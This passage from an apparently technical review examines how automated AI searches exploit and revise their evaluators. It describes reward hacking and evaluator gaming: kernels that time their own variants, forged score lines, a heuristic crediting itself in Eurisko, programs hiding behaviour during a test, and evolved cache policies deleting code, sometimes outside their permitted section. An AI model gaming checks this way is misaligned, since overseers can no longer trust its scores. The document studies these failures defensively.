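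Liu and colleagues also compared old and new proxies, as in the two-by-two table. They fitted a run's first proxy and its best later one to the same results, then used each to rank the same 40 later candidates. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the top three, the score rose from 0.69 with the first proxy to 0.97 with the later one for battery charging, from 0 to 0.69 for network traffic, and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical device.

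Better proxies didn't always speed up the search by much. On the optical device, switching off proxy evolution reduced the average improvement over the run from 316% (± 7) to 300% (± 45), which is within the variation between runs. The final improvement fell more clearly, from 656% (± 120) to 430% (± 77). Janus also depends entirely on the full evaluator, which was a simulation in all five tasks. If people had to patch a loophole in that simulation, every score in the archive would be out of date again.

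### CompoundingKernel: fixes only at restarts

*CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a search at Amazon in which people approved changes to the evaluator while more than a thousand agents were writing GPU kernels. The changes took effect only at a "warm restart", when the system stopped the agents, updated their tools and checks, and restarted them with the same archive. The agents had no memory of their own, so each one read the archive and continued from there.

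The team began limiting each restart to one change after an earlier restart had combined several. That restart increased the number of candidates evaluated per hour 3.6-fold, but nobody could tell how much each change had contributed. Likewise, if people patch a loophole in the evaluator and add a criterion at the same time, they can't tell which change lowered a candidate's score.

Qu and colleagues treated old scores differently depending on what had gone wrong:

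- If a record-holder failed a later check on unusual inputs, it lost its place but kept its measured speed. The measurement was still correct, although the kernel was not good enough.
- For a time, a fault in the scoring code let kernels pass after running only some of the required tests. The team demoted the affected kernels, because those results were invalid.
- Late in the run, the team changed the formula for ranking kernels. The archive contained each kernel's time on every test input, so the system could calculate new scores without running the kernels again.

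The formula changed from average speedup to a score based on the hardware's limits. If $t_k$ is the kernel's time, $t_b$ the baseline's time and $t_{\text{sol}}$ the shortest time the hardware allows, the new score for one input is

$$S = \frac{t_b - t_{\text{sol}}}{(t_k - t_{\text{sol}}) + (t_b - t_{\text{sol}})}.$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware's limit scores 1. Suppose the baseline takes 10 ms on each of two inputs and the limit is 1 ms on each. Kernel X takes 1.2 ms on the first input and 10 ms on the second, and kernel Y takes 4 ms on both.

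| | Geometric mean speedup | Mean of the new score |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel X | **2.89** | 0.739 |
| Kernel Y | 2.50 | **0.750** |

The ranking reverses even though none of the measured times changed. If the archive had stored only each kernel's average speedup over both inputs, the system would have had to run both kernels again.

One kernel's history shows how a rule change can lower a score. For about a third of the run, an important line of kernels chose between several versions of their code by timing them on first use. The team decided that this was a reward hack and banned it. When an agent removed the timing, the measured speedup fell from 25.36× to 23.88×. The new rule caused this drop, which could be mistaken for a setback on a score chart, and the search soon recovered the loss.

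#### Official scores and local scores

The agents were working on SOL-ExecBench, a public benchmark, but they never saw its official scores. They saw only measurements from Amazon's own machines, which ran at a higher clock speed than the official machines. The same 235 kernels had an average speedup of 5.30× in the local measurements and 4.47× in a set of mostly official measurements. The ratio between local and official speedups varied by kernel, so a single conversion factor would have corrected the scores only roughly.

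The official scores aren't quite a held-out test, because people used the public rankings to decide which kernels to submit and, from late October 2026, to give more agents to problems where Amazon was close behind the leader. The rankings reveal far less than exact scores would, but they still influenced the search.

On 11 November 2026, the system ranked first on the three public boards it had entered, and its kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's baseline. Qu and colleagues ran the main search only once and didn't test it without the restart rule or with official scores visible. The ranking therefore shows that a long search can work under these rules, but not how much the rules helped.

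### The records a revision should leave

Qu and colleagues keep a log that the system can add to but never edit. The system saves a candidate's files before adding its log entry, so an entry never points to incomplete data. It identifies each candidate by a code calculated from the candidate's contents, which prevents duplicates after a crash. The archive that the agents read is a copy built from this log, so the team can change how it ranks candidates without losing the original measurements. They also publish a list of their main results, with the date of each and whether it came from the official site or their own machines.

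Such a log can tell people what happened to each candidate, but they also need an entry for the revision itself. For the circle-packing patch described earlier, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | version 2, replacing version 1 after 4,000 candidates |
| Change | shrinks overlapping circles before adding up the radii |
| Reason | a candidate had inflated its radii within the tolerance |
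| Approval | name and date |
| Scores affected | all scores from version 1 |
| Treatment of old scores | kept in the log, no longer used to choose parents |
| Treatment of old packings | kept, and rescored before the search builds on them |
| Honest packing, versions 1 and 2 | 2.6350 and 2.6350 |
| Inflated packing, versions 1 and 2 | 2.6358 and 2.6345 |

The last two rows are the two-by-two comparison. A larger sample that includes candidates from the middle of the ranking would be better, because a revision may affect them differently from the top candidates. EvoRS makes a similar comparison on recent responses before adopting an edit.

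People should also store the old evaluator in a form that still runs, with its test data and random seeds. For an LLM judge, that includes the exact model version and prompt. The provider may later withdraw that version, making it impossible to score new candidates with the old judge. It is safest to run both evaluators on the sample at the time of the revision.

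## Evaluators written or revised by AI systems

AI systems now propose many evaluator revisions, and some write the whole evaluator. The reviser can be a person, a separate AI system or the system being scored, and each arrangement needs its own protection against revisions that raise scores without improving the evaluator.

### Who revises the evaluator

When people revise an evaluator, their main protection is evidence they didn't use in the revision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that experts label fresh cases independently of each other and keep those cases out of the judge's development. *Grading the Grader* (2026) describes a revision that raised scores by reducing false rejections. A grader of data-analysis agents originally took the last number in an agent's output as its answer. Changing it to look for the answer near certain keywords raised the share of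 correct answers it recognised by 60 percentage points. The researchers observed no case where the grader accepted a wrong answer.

Correcting an evaluator's grading code can change how systems rank. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) regraded the banking tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, after its maintainers had corrected the grading code. No pass became a fail, but 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 submissions changed order, and one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

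Nobody rewards a separate AI system, such as the designer in EvoRS, when scores rise, so it has no direct incentive to raise them. EvoRS also tests each edit on recent responses before adopting it. Using a separate system helps less if both systems make the same mistakes, as the two judges in BAITBENCH sometimes did. A judge from another model family may make different mistakes, but it may also use the scale differently. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that such a grader ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher, so people would have to reset any pass mark.

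A system that revises its own evaluator can raise its score by making the evaluator more lenient, so something the system can't edit has to approve the revisions. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, the same search edits both workers and judges, but a new judge takes over only if it does best on the anchor, which the search can't edit.

### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

Eurisko was an early program in which the things being scored could edit the records behind their scores. Douglas Lenat conceived it in 1976 to discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in areas such as chip design and a game about battle fleets. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored every concept as a record with named fields, including the concept's worth and creator.

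Eurisko changed a concept's worth according to its results. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*, the worth of an energy gun in the fleet game fell from 500 to 100, on a scale up to 1,000. At first, every concept's creator field contained "Lenat", but as the program ran, more and more of them contained the name of the heuristic that had produced the concept.

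One heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other useful heuristics, which would cause the program to use it more often. The source is a short, secondhand LessWrong wiki entry by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 (Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg) and cubefox. If it is accurate, the program had good reason to favor heuristics that produced other good ones, but it let heuristics write to the field that determined the credit. This loophole resembles the one used by the candidate that printed a forged score line.

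Lenat usually left Eurisko running overnight and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors or poor heuristics by hand. A more reliable protection would be a creator field that only the program's fixed code can fill in. Lenat also made the program's control code editable so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reports that its changes always caused bugs.

### The circularity argument

Eurisko's problem was one of access, which better permissions could fix. There is also a more general objection to letting a system revise its own evaluator:

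1. To call a revised evaluator better, one needs a standard to compare it with, such as a set of correct verdicts.
2. If the system under test supplies that standard, agreement with it shows that the system is consistent, but not that its verdicts are right.
3. Therefore, something outside the system has to decide whether the revision is an improvement.

A simple calculation illustrates the second premise. Suppose that an evaluator and its standard each give the right pass/fail verdict in 80% of cases. If their errors are independent, they agree in

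$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$$

of cases. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree in all of them. A revision could therefore raise agreement from 68% to 100% while accuracy stays at 80%.

The first premise seems right, but the standard doesn't have to be a set of labels. *RubricCraft* (2026) accepts the premise, noting that a rubric's quality "cannot be read off the scores it produces", and compares grades with human judgments. Some checks need only a known fact about the task. For example, rotating a circle packing by 90 degrees shouldn't change its score. If it does, the evaluator has an error, which can be detected without knowing the correct score.

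Checks like this can expose a bad evaluator but can't prove that one is good, since an evaluator that gave every packing the same score would also pass. *Benchmark Factory* uses two such checks. One tests whether the grader ranks agents in an expected order, and the other tests whether its scores stay within an allowed range. A deliberately bad grader that read only each agent's account of its work, not the code, still ranked the agents in the expected order. It failed the range check because its scores were all between 0.90 and 1.00.

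The second premise is less secure because a system can gather evidence that doesn't depend on its own opinion. If an agent claims that its program sorts a list, but the program's output is out of order, the claim is false even if the agent ran the test itself. Running programs and inspecting their outputs can therefore supply information that would otherwise come from labels.

The reply is limited because the agent still chooses what to inspect and interprets what it finds, and it may overlook the same requirement in both the work and the inspection. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the third step. A revision needs some information that the system can't control, but this can be a fixed task description and honest observations rather than an outside judge's verdict.

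### Inspecting outputs instead of using labels

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this reply directly. Its system improves an agent and its evaluator while working on a single task, without reference answers or benchmark scores. The agent and the evaluator each consist of instructions and procedures around an LLM whose weights stay fixed.

In one example, a budget workbook had to contain consistent expense totals and the correct after-tax revenue. The first evaluator checked only labels and headers. A revised version read the relevant cells, which made it possible to recalculate the totals.

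After a first round with two attempts, each round works like this:

1. The agent attempts the task once with its current instructions and once with a proposed revision.
2. The current evaluator and a proposed new one inspect the same outputs with tools and record what they found.
3. A reviewer with fixed instructions compares the two reports twice, in opposite orders. The new evaluator takes over only if it wins both times.
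4. The chosen evaluator's findings guide the selection of the best output so far. The agent's revised instructions survive only if the output they just produced is the one selected.

The last rule separates revisions to the evaluator from revisions to the agent's instructions. If a better evaluator shows that an earlier output was correct, the agent's new instructions get no credit for that. The task requirements also stay fixed, so revising the evaluator can't make the task easier.

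Lin and colleagues tested the system on 600 office-workflow tasks from AutomationBench and 97 banking tasks from τ³-bench. Each figure is the average pass rate over three runs.

| Method | AutomationBench (%) | Banking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 22.3 | 35.1 |
| Best of six attempts, chosen by the initial evaluator | 31.2 | 40.5 |
| Best competing method without outside feedback | 33.7 | 45.4 |
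| Verify by Doing | 37.0 | 49.5 |
| Verify by Doing, without active inspection | 34.3 | 46.0 |
| Verify by Doing, without revising the evaluator | 35.4 | 47.1 |
| Search guided by the benchmark's own scores | 42.6 | 56.4 |

The system achieved about 70% of the improvement possible with the benchmark's own scores, which is strong evidence that inspection can partly replace labels. The comparison favours the last row, because its search relied on the same scores later used to evaluate it.

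The evidence for revising the evaluator is weaker. Revising it added 1.6 points on AutomationBench and 2.4 on the banking tasks, with standard deviations of around two points across runs. Active inspection added 2.7 and 3.5 points. On a third set of 133 professional tasks, the full system beat the best competitor by 2.3 points, and revising the evaluator again helped on average.

The strongest competitor on AutomationBench was an adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine that used task observations instead of its usual labelled anchor, so the result doesn't show that inspection is better than an anchor. In the main experiments, Verify by Doing also used a single model for every role, including the reviewer. Errors that this model tends to miss could therefore go undetected at every step, and Lin and colleagues found remaining errors in how the system interpreted evidence.

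### VeriEvolve: self-written tests and small repairs

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI-written evaluator is wrong, which better outputs don't show. It used MCPMark, a benchmark where agents change files, databases and other digital workspaces. Experts spent several hours on each task and the program that checks its result. VeriEvolve writes its own evaluator from the task's instructions, without access to that program, and keeps the evaluator fixed while a search improves the agent's workflow.

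For the 30 file-system tasks, Claude wrote both the evaluators and 141 test cases. The evaluators agreed with the human-written programs on all 141. They agreed on 113 of the 122 distinct results that agents later produced, wrongly accepting three and wrongly rejecting six. This gap fits the circularity argument, because tests written by the evaluator's author tend to miss what the evaluator misses.

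One of the three false acceptances shows how this happens. The agent had to reproduce a folder structure and put a placeholder file in each empty folder. The evaluator looked for placeholders in only five of the eight folders that needed one. Claude's test case for this requirement left out all the placeholders, so the incomplete check still rejected it. A weaker agent, running the model GLM-5.2, left out only the three placeholders that the evaluator didn't check for, and passed.

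To repair the evaluator, VeriEvolve compared this result with a correct one from a stronger agent. It then wrote pairs of test cases, one with a particular error and one without. It accepted a revision only if the new evaluator judged these cases correctly and kept all earlier verdicts, a rule much like Reward Engine's. In the folder task, the repair added three lines of code. The same procedure removed the other two false acceptances. Under its rule, VeriEvolve rejected two of the six revisions it proposed.

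Small repairs also worked better than rewriting the evaluator, at least on the one task where Li, Yuksel and colleagues compared them. The evaluator for a debugging task didn't check that the corrected code was present. Claude tried four times to regenerate it without help and failed each time. When given examples of a correct and an incorrect result and told to make only a local change, Claude succeeded within two to three attempts. It received the examples and the restriction together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

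Without seeing the human-written programs, the system could repair errors but could not reliably find them. Those programs identified all three false acceptances, confirmed that the stronger agent's results were correct, and determined which evaluators were good enough for the search. Li, Yuksel and colleagues checked afterwards whether disagreement between the two agents could have replaced this outside check. Among 21 results the evaluators had accepted, disagreement would have flagged all three errors, but also 10 of the 18 correct results. The stronger agent is also an imperfect reference, since one of the 36 results it got past its evaluators in the full study was wrong.

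The evaluators were still useful to the search. When scored by the human-written programs, the weaker agent solved 6 of the 30 tasks before the search and 18 after it, while the stronger one went from 27 to 30. The experiment didn't test whether repeated attempts with the same compute could have produced part of these gains.

### Ten labelled examples

VeriEvolve relied on a complete outside check for every task. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller outside standard, an anchor of ten items. Its system builds an evaluator from small detectors for particular faults. The search favours combinations of detectors that agree with the anchor, and also uses the detectors' consensus on unlabelled outputs. A second anchor, which the search never reads, serves as an audit.

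The evolved evaluator then guides an agent as it improves its own skills. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain this preserved:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the evolved evaluator}}{\text{gain with correct answers or the best available rubric}}.$$

On held-out tests in coding, database queries and report writing, this was between 88% and 110%. Figures can exceed 100% by chance, and because even the best available rubric is imperfect.

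Without the anchor's protections, the evaluator collapsed into a detector that gave the search no useful information. Consensus alone can't prevent this, since detectors that never find a fault always agree with each other. The agent's skills also came to exploit the report rubric. An independent judge detected this, and adding or changing a single detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it had a preference.

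The audit matters because a search can easily fit ten items by chance. If each item has a yes/no label and an evaluator guesses at random, it gets all ten right with probability $1/1{,}024$. Among 1,000 such evaluators, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{1024}\right)^{1000} \approx 62\%.$$

That lucky evaluator would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of also getting ten unseen items right.

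### Can an agent design a whole evaluation?

Deciding what to test is harder than verifying one task. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to design an entire evaluation that would score and rank models much as 14 established benchmarks of coding, professional work and reasoning do. Each agent had three hours, with $100 for its own thinking and $100 for trial tests. It had to submit at least 100 questions, with grading code and fixed weights.

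During development, the agents could test four models and see results from six of the benchmarks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues then ran the finished evaluations on those four models and nine hidden ones, and compared the results with those from all 14 benchmarks.

Two measures compare the new evaluation with a benchmark. *Pairwise agreement* is the share of model pairs that both put in the same order, with half credit for ties, so guessing would give about 50%. *Concordance* is stricter because it also requires the scores to match, with 100 for a perfect match.

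| Evaluation designed by | Agreement, visible benchmarks (%) | Agreement, hidden benchmarks (%) | Concordance, visible | Concordance, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | **76.5** | 73.7 | 17.8 | **26.1** |
| Kimi K3 | 70.4 | **77.7** | 16.6 | 19.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0 | 71.4 | 21.0 | 24.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.3 | 68.2 | **23.4** | 20.9 |
| People, by sampling public tasks | 66.9 | 69.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |

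The best evaluations agreed with about 75% of the benchmarks' pairwise rankings overall. Because the benchmarks disagree with each other, no single evaluation could agree with more than about 91%. The evaluation with the highest concordance with the visible benchmarks ranked fourth on the hidden ones, so agreement with the visible benchmarks was a poor guide to which design would work best elsewhere.

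The last row shows a simple design in which people chose 16 public sources and drew 120 questions from them. Its figures cover twelve models rather than thirteen. On the same twelve, seven of the eight complete agent designs had better concordance than this human design, but only four had better pairwise agreement. The agent designs' advantage is therefore fairly small for a search that only has to identify the better candidate.

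Some agents found and repaired faulty questions in their trial tests, but their finished evaluations still had basic problems, such as cutting off answers or letting a few questions determine most of a score. The ninth agent's evaluation ran out of money before it had tested all the models. Each agent made only one attempt, so the ranking of the agents themselves is uncertain. Ranking a varied group of models is also easier than telling apart the similar candidates in a mature search.

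### Judges as advisers

EvalResearchBench applied its outside standard only to finished evaluators. A search that uses such a standard to choose between candidates can also exploit errors in the standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes such a case in an early system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores.

An LLM replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text that the scoring code couldn't parse, and the code silently gave everything a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the placeholder as the best rubric, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

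Wahi argues from cases like this that an LLM judge should advise rather than have the final say. The cases come from months of work on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. Wahi counts eleven kinds of failure, although the catalogue has twelve entries:

| Source of the failure | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The judge | Praised code with serious hidden defects; treated a stray semicolon as worse than an illegal three-year contract term; rejected correct explanations in unexpected words; chose a score before giving its reasons |
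| The scoring code | Filled in default scores; crashed on correct answers in a new format; failed correct quotations that left out unimportant words |
| The labels | Marked contract violations as compliant; demanded that an agent report an ordinary full stop as a violation |
| The optimisation | Found cached answers; copied the judge's favourite phrases; tuned a judge to a few examples |

The phrase-copying raised one measured pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding problems. The impossible test about the full stop proved useful because agents that had read the cached answers passed it, scoring 47 out of 47 overall. The same system scored 68.1% without access to the files. Wahi now includes impossible tests on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

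In Wahi's current design, one LLM diagnoses failures, another proposes a change to the instructions and a third, the "Teacher", reviews it. None of them can apply the change. Let $M(p)$ be 1 if change $p$ passes a set of mechanical checks, $T(p)$ be 1 if the Teacher approves it, and $R$ be the pass rate on the training cases. The system keeps $p$ only if

$$M(p) = 1, \qquad T(p) = 1, \qquad R(\text{after}) \ge R(\text{before}).$$

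The Teacher can therefore block a change but can't approve one that fails the mechanical checks. These checks limit the size of a change, verify that the output format is unchanged, and scan for instructions to read files or run commands.

#### What the design leaves open

This division of power is sensible, but it only partly limits the influence of LLM judges. In the two contract suites with free-form answers, another LLM judge decides which cases pass, so $R$ also depends on an LLM. The Teacher is open to the same biases. The LLM that proposes changes retains the Teacher's objections for up to three attempts, and Wahi acknowledges that it may learn to satisfy the Teacher instead of improving the instructions.

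Wahi lists three failures as open because no mechanical check solves them. They include misjudging which defects are most serious and rejecting correct explanations that are worded differently. The remedies for excessive leniency are partial, and Wahi has not measured their effect.

The automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. One of the 13 is the placeholder rubric, though Wahi says elsewhere that the system promoted it until the human audit. The count also doesn't show how many good changes the checks rejected.

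Wahi's evidence that rewriting a rubric doesn't help is suggestive at best. The judge exactly matched the reference scores on 25 of 54 code directories (46.3%) at the start and 23 (42.6%) after four rounds of rewriting. Making the judge give its reasons before its score then raised the count to 28 (51.9%). The order of reasons and scores may matter, but a gain of three directories over the starting point could be chance.

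### What anchors cannot do

Almost every safeguard described here that doesn't rely on a complete outside check uses some kind of anchor, which may be too small, mislabelled or out of date.

A small anchor often fails to show which of two evaluators is better. If one is right in 90% of cases and the other in 80%, with independent errors, the worse evaluator scores higher on ten items about 16% of the time and ties about 21% of the time. A larger anchor reduces this problem, but only for the kinds of case it contains. The Red Queen system's anchor of human-written papers, for example, could not reveal a bias in favour of AI-written ones.

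Wrong labels in an anchor can make a worse evaluator score higher than a better one. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator agrees with only 95% of them, while an evaluator that has learned the same mistakes can reach 100%. Wahi saw the consequences in a compliance system after faulty software had marked a contract as acceptable even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the agent's tax rules. Accepting any change that raises the measured pass rate can't prevent this, because deleting the correct rules raises it.

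A disagreement between a strong evaluator and the anchor is therefore a reason to recheck the label as well as the evaluator. This is harder when AI systems also wrote some of the labels. In Wahi's code-quality benchmark, people scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39. As Wahi points out, agreement on those 39 shows only that the judge matches another model.

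An anchor can also become outdated when the search finds something its labels don't cover. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, call the general problem the "verifier gap" and distinguish two versions. In the first, people know what would count as success but have to wait for the answer, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the second, no existing test can measure a new idea's value, because its main uses will appear only after people have adopted it. They give entropy as an example, since its value came from later theories and technologies.

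Adding more old labels doesn't solve the second version, because those labels all reflect what people already knew how to value. Cao and Yang suggest letting some exploration continue without immediate proof that it is useful. In an automated search, this could mean keeping some unusual candidates in the archive despite their low scores, so that people can rescore them when they have a better evaluator.

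## Whether a revised evaluator is gamed in turn

Most of the repairs described so far began with a failure that somebody had noticed. Once the search resumes against the repaired evaluator, it may find a failure that nobody has noticed yet. A simple argument suggests that it always will:

1. Every evaluator is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal, so it has loopholes.
2. A strong search finds them.
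3. A patch closes the loopholes that people know about, but leaves others open or adds new ones.
4. Therefore, exploits return after every patch.

The conclusion would follow if the premises held everywhere, but each has exceptions, and for some tasks these are enough to stop the cycle of gaming and revision.

### Exact checks and a theorem about proxies

Some evaluators score candidates exactly according to the formal problem. The repaired circle-packing evaluator, which shrinks overlapping circles before scoring, can't give a high score to a bad packing. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, is similarly exact. But both are exact only for the problem as written, and a mathematician may have formalised the wrong statement. The checking code also still needs protection from candidates that tamper with it.

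For most other evaluators, a well-known theorem seems to support the pessimist. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let $J_q(\pi)$ be the average true reward of policy $\pi$, and $J_E(\pi)$ its average reward under the proxy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies with

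$$J_E(\pi') > J_E(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_q(\pi') < J_q(\pi),$$

so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the score and makes the real result worse. The theorem states that over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

Randomness is what makes this condition so demanding. Suppose that a program can return one of three outputs:

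| Output | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 10 |

The score puts the individual outputs in the right order, but it can still misrank programs that choose among them at random. A program that returns C 30% of the time and A otherwise has a higher average quality than one that always returns B (3 against 1), but a lower average score (3 against 5). To rule out every reversal of this kind, a score that varies at all has to be a straight-line function of quality, $E = aq + b$ with $a > 0$, and people who knew $q$ precisely enough to build one would have little need for a proxy.

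The theorem guarantees that a reversal exists somewhere among all possible policies, but a search may never reach it, and in the example the highest-scoring output is still the best one. The result also doesn't carry over to restricted sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave the same way. If programs may only return A, B or C with certainty, one such proxy gives A a score of 0 and both B and C a score of 10. It ties two outputs of different quality, so it doesn't match the true ranking, but it never puts a worse output ahead of a better one.

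That leaves open whether any particular evaluator is unhackable. A finite set of circle packings can still include packings with inflated radii. Evaluators that average over random seeds or test cases compare mixtures of good and bad results, so the reversal in the example may also recur with them.

### Limits on the search and on the supply of loopholes

Whether a strong search finds the loopholes depends on how many candidates it tries. If each new candidate had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a particular exploit, a run of 5,000 candidates would have about a 0.5% chance of finding it, and a run of a million would have about a 63% chance.

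These figures are based on a constant chance throughout the run, but a search builds on partial success. Suppose that an exploit needs three specific edits, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a new candidate. If each edit raises the score by itself, the search can collect them one at a time, in about 3,000 candidates. If the score rises only when all three are present, the search has to find them together, which would take about a billion candidates. Inflating the radii of a circle packing is easy to discover because every small increase raises the score. A realistic run may never find an exploit whose intermediate steps don't raise the score.

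The supply of loopholes can also run out. Imagine an evaluator with ten loopholes, where each patch closes one and adds half a new one on average. The expected total is

$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots = 20,$$

so the exploits stop after about 20 patches. If each patch adds more than one loophole on average, the process may never end.

Whether a revised evaluator is gamed in turn depends on the patch. Checking that a program's output has the right length closes every exploit that relied on a wrong length and is unlikely to open a new loophole. Adding an LLM judge introduces all of that judge's biases. A patch can also reopen an old loophole unless people keep the old exploits as regression tests.

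### Over-optimisation and repeated retraining

According to the argument so far, whether a revised evaluator is gamed in turn depends on numbers that people rarely know. Experiments on reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers, provide some of these numbers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against a smaller model as the evaluator and measured "true" quality with the large one. As optimisation continued, the evaluator's score kept rising, but the true quality typically rose, peaked and then fell.

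Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the original language model, which measures how far optimisation has moved it. The gain in true quality was close to

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \quad \text{or} \quad d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The left formula applies to generating $n$ answers and picking the one with the highest score, and the right one applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator and differ between the two methods.

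Picking the best of $n$ answers gives $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so $d$ grows very slowly with $n$. With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true gain peaks when $n$ is about 150 and, if the formula held that far, would return to zero only when $n$ is about 24 million. The language models in these experiments are several generations old, so the fitted values are mainly of historical interest.

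Gao, Schulman and Hilton also worked out what retraining the evaluator might achieve. Suppose that people divide a reinforcement learning run into $k$ epochs, train a new reward model for each, and find that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Each epoch covers a distance of $d/k$, so the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

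This curve peaks $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high as before. Each revision would therefore allow as much real improvement as the original reward model did. This is close to the best case, since it requires each new reward model to score the new answers as accurately as the first one scored the old answers.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated revision in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then optimises the language model against it. In the iterated version, developers collect people's judgements of the improved model's answers, retrain the reward model on them and optimise again. The study used AlpacaFarm, a simulated setting in which models replace the human judges.

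Over-optimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the simulated preferences, so the evaluator became harder to exploit in this setting. The improvements got smaller in later rounds, which suggests that assuming constant $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is too optimistic, although there may simply have been less left to improve.

Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far optimisation could go. Rounds that started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. A program search avoids this problem if people delete the exploits from its archive.

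The simulation is a favourable case because every round used fresh labels from the same standard that defined success. If a team's new labels come from a judge with a persistent bias, retraining will preserve that bias.

### Ofria's self-copying programs

Some searches have beaten a patch outright. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of unexpected results from researchers who work on artificial evolution. In one, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. A program that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied itself faster. Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with harmful mutations, without this advantage interfering. So whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself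 faster than its parent.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

He patched the test by drawing its inputs at random from the same distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose because programs evolved to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. A program that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. If it survives, it gets the benefit in about half of its later runs.

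Repeating the test would have reduced this advantage without removing it. A program that performs the task with probability $p$ passes all $m$ tests by looking slow with probability $(1-p)^m$. With ten tests, a program that performs the task 10% of the time still passes 35% of the time. In his final patch, Ofria dropped the separate test and instead tracked copying speeds along each line of descent in the normal environment, removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

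That patch worked, so the story only partly supports the pessimist. The earlier versions measured behaviour in a different setting from the one where it counted, and exploits continued until Ofria measured it in the setting that counted. The story is also an anecdote from a collection of surprising results, so it is weak evidence of how often patches fail.

### A cache policy that kept everything

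The evidence doesn't show that a patch failed in a more recent project, although two exploits make it look like another such case. An LLM keeps intermediate results for every token of a prompt in its *KV cache*, which takes up a lot of memory when the prompt is long. An eviction policy decides which results to discard. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved the code of such policies and scored each one by how well the LLM did on a long-prompt benchmark with the reduced cache.

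The selection function ranked the tokens and kept the best $k$. In two runs, the search deleted the five characters that cut the list down to $k$, so the resulting policies kept every token. At a setting meant to discard 88% of the cache, these policies scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for an LLM with its full cache. The evaluator did not check how many tokens a policy kept. Poudel and colleagues added that check and restored the missing characters, after which the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The project's best policy scored 84.6.

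In another run, the search made the same deletion in code that it was not supposed to edit. Comments in the file marked the editable section, but the search software did not enforce the boundary. The exploit replaced a legitimate policy as the top candidate. That policy had scored 90.7 in a slightly easier setting, close to the 91.2 that the project's best policy scored there.

The order of these failures is unclear because Poudel and colleagues number them 1 and 2 but describe the run with failure 2 as an earlier one. Nothing they report suggests that this exploit got past the length check. It also kept every token, so a working check would have rejected it. The search seems to have found two ways to exploit the same loophole. The length check stops both exploits, while an enforced editing boundary would have stopped only one.

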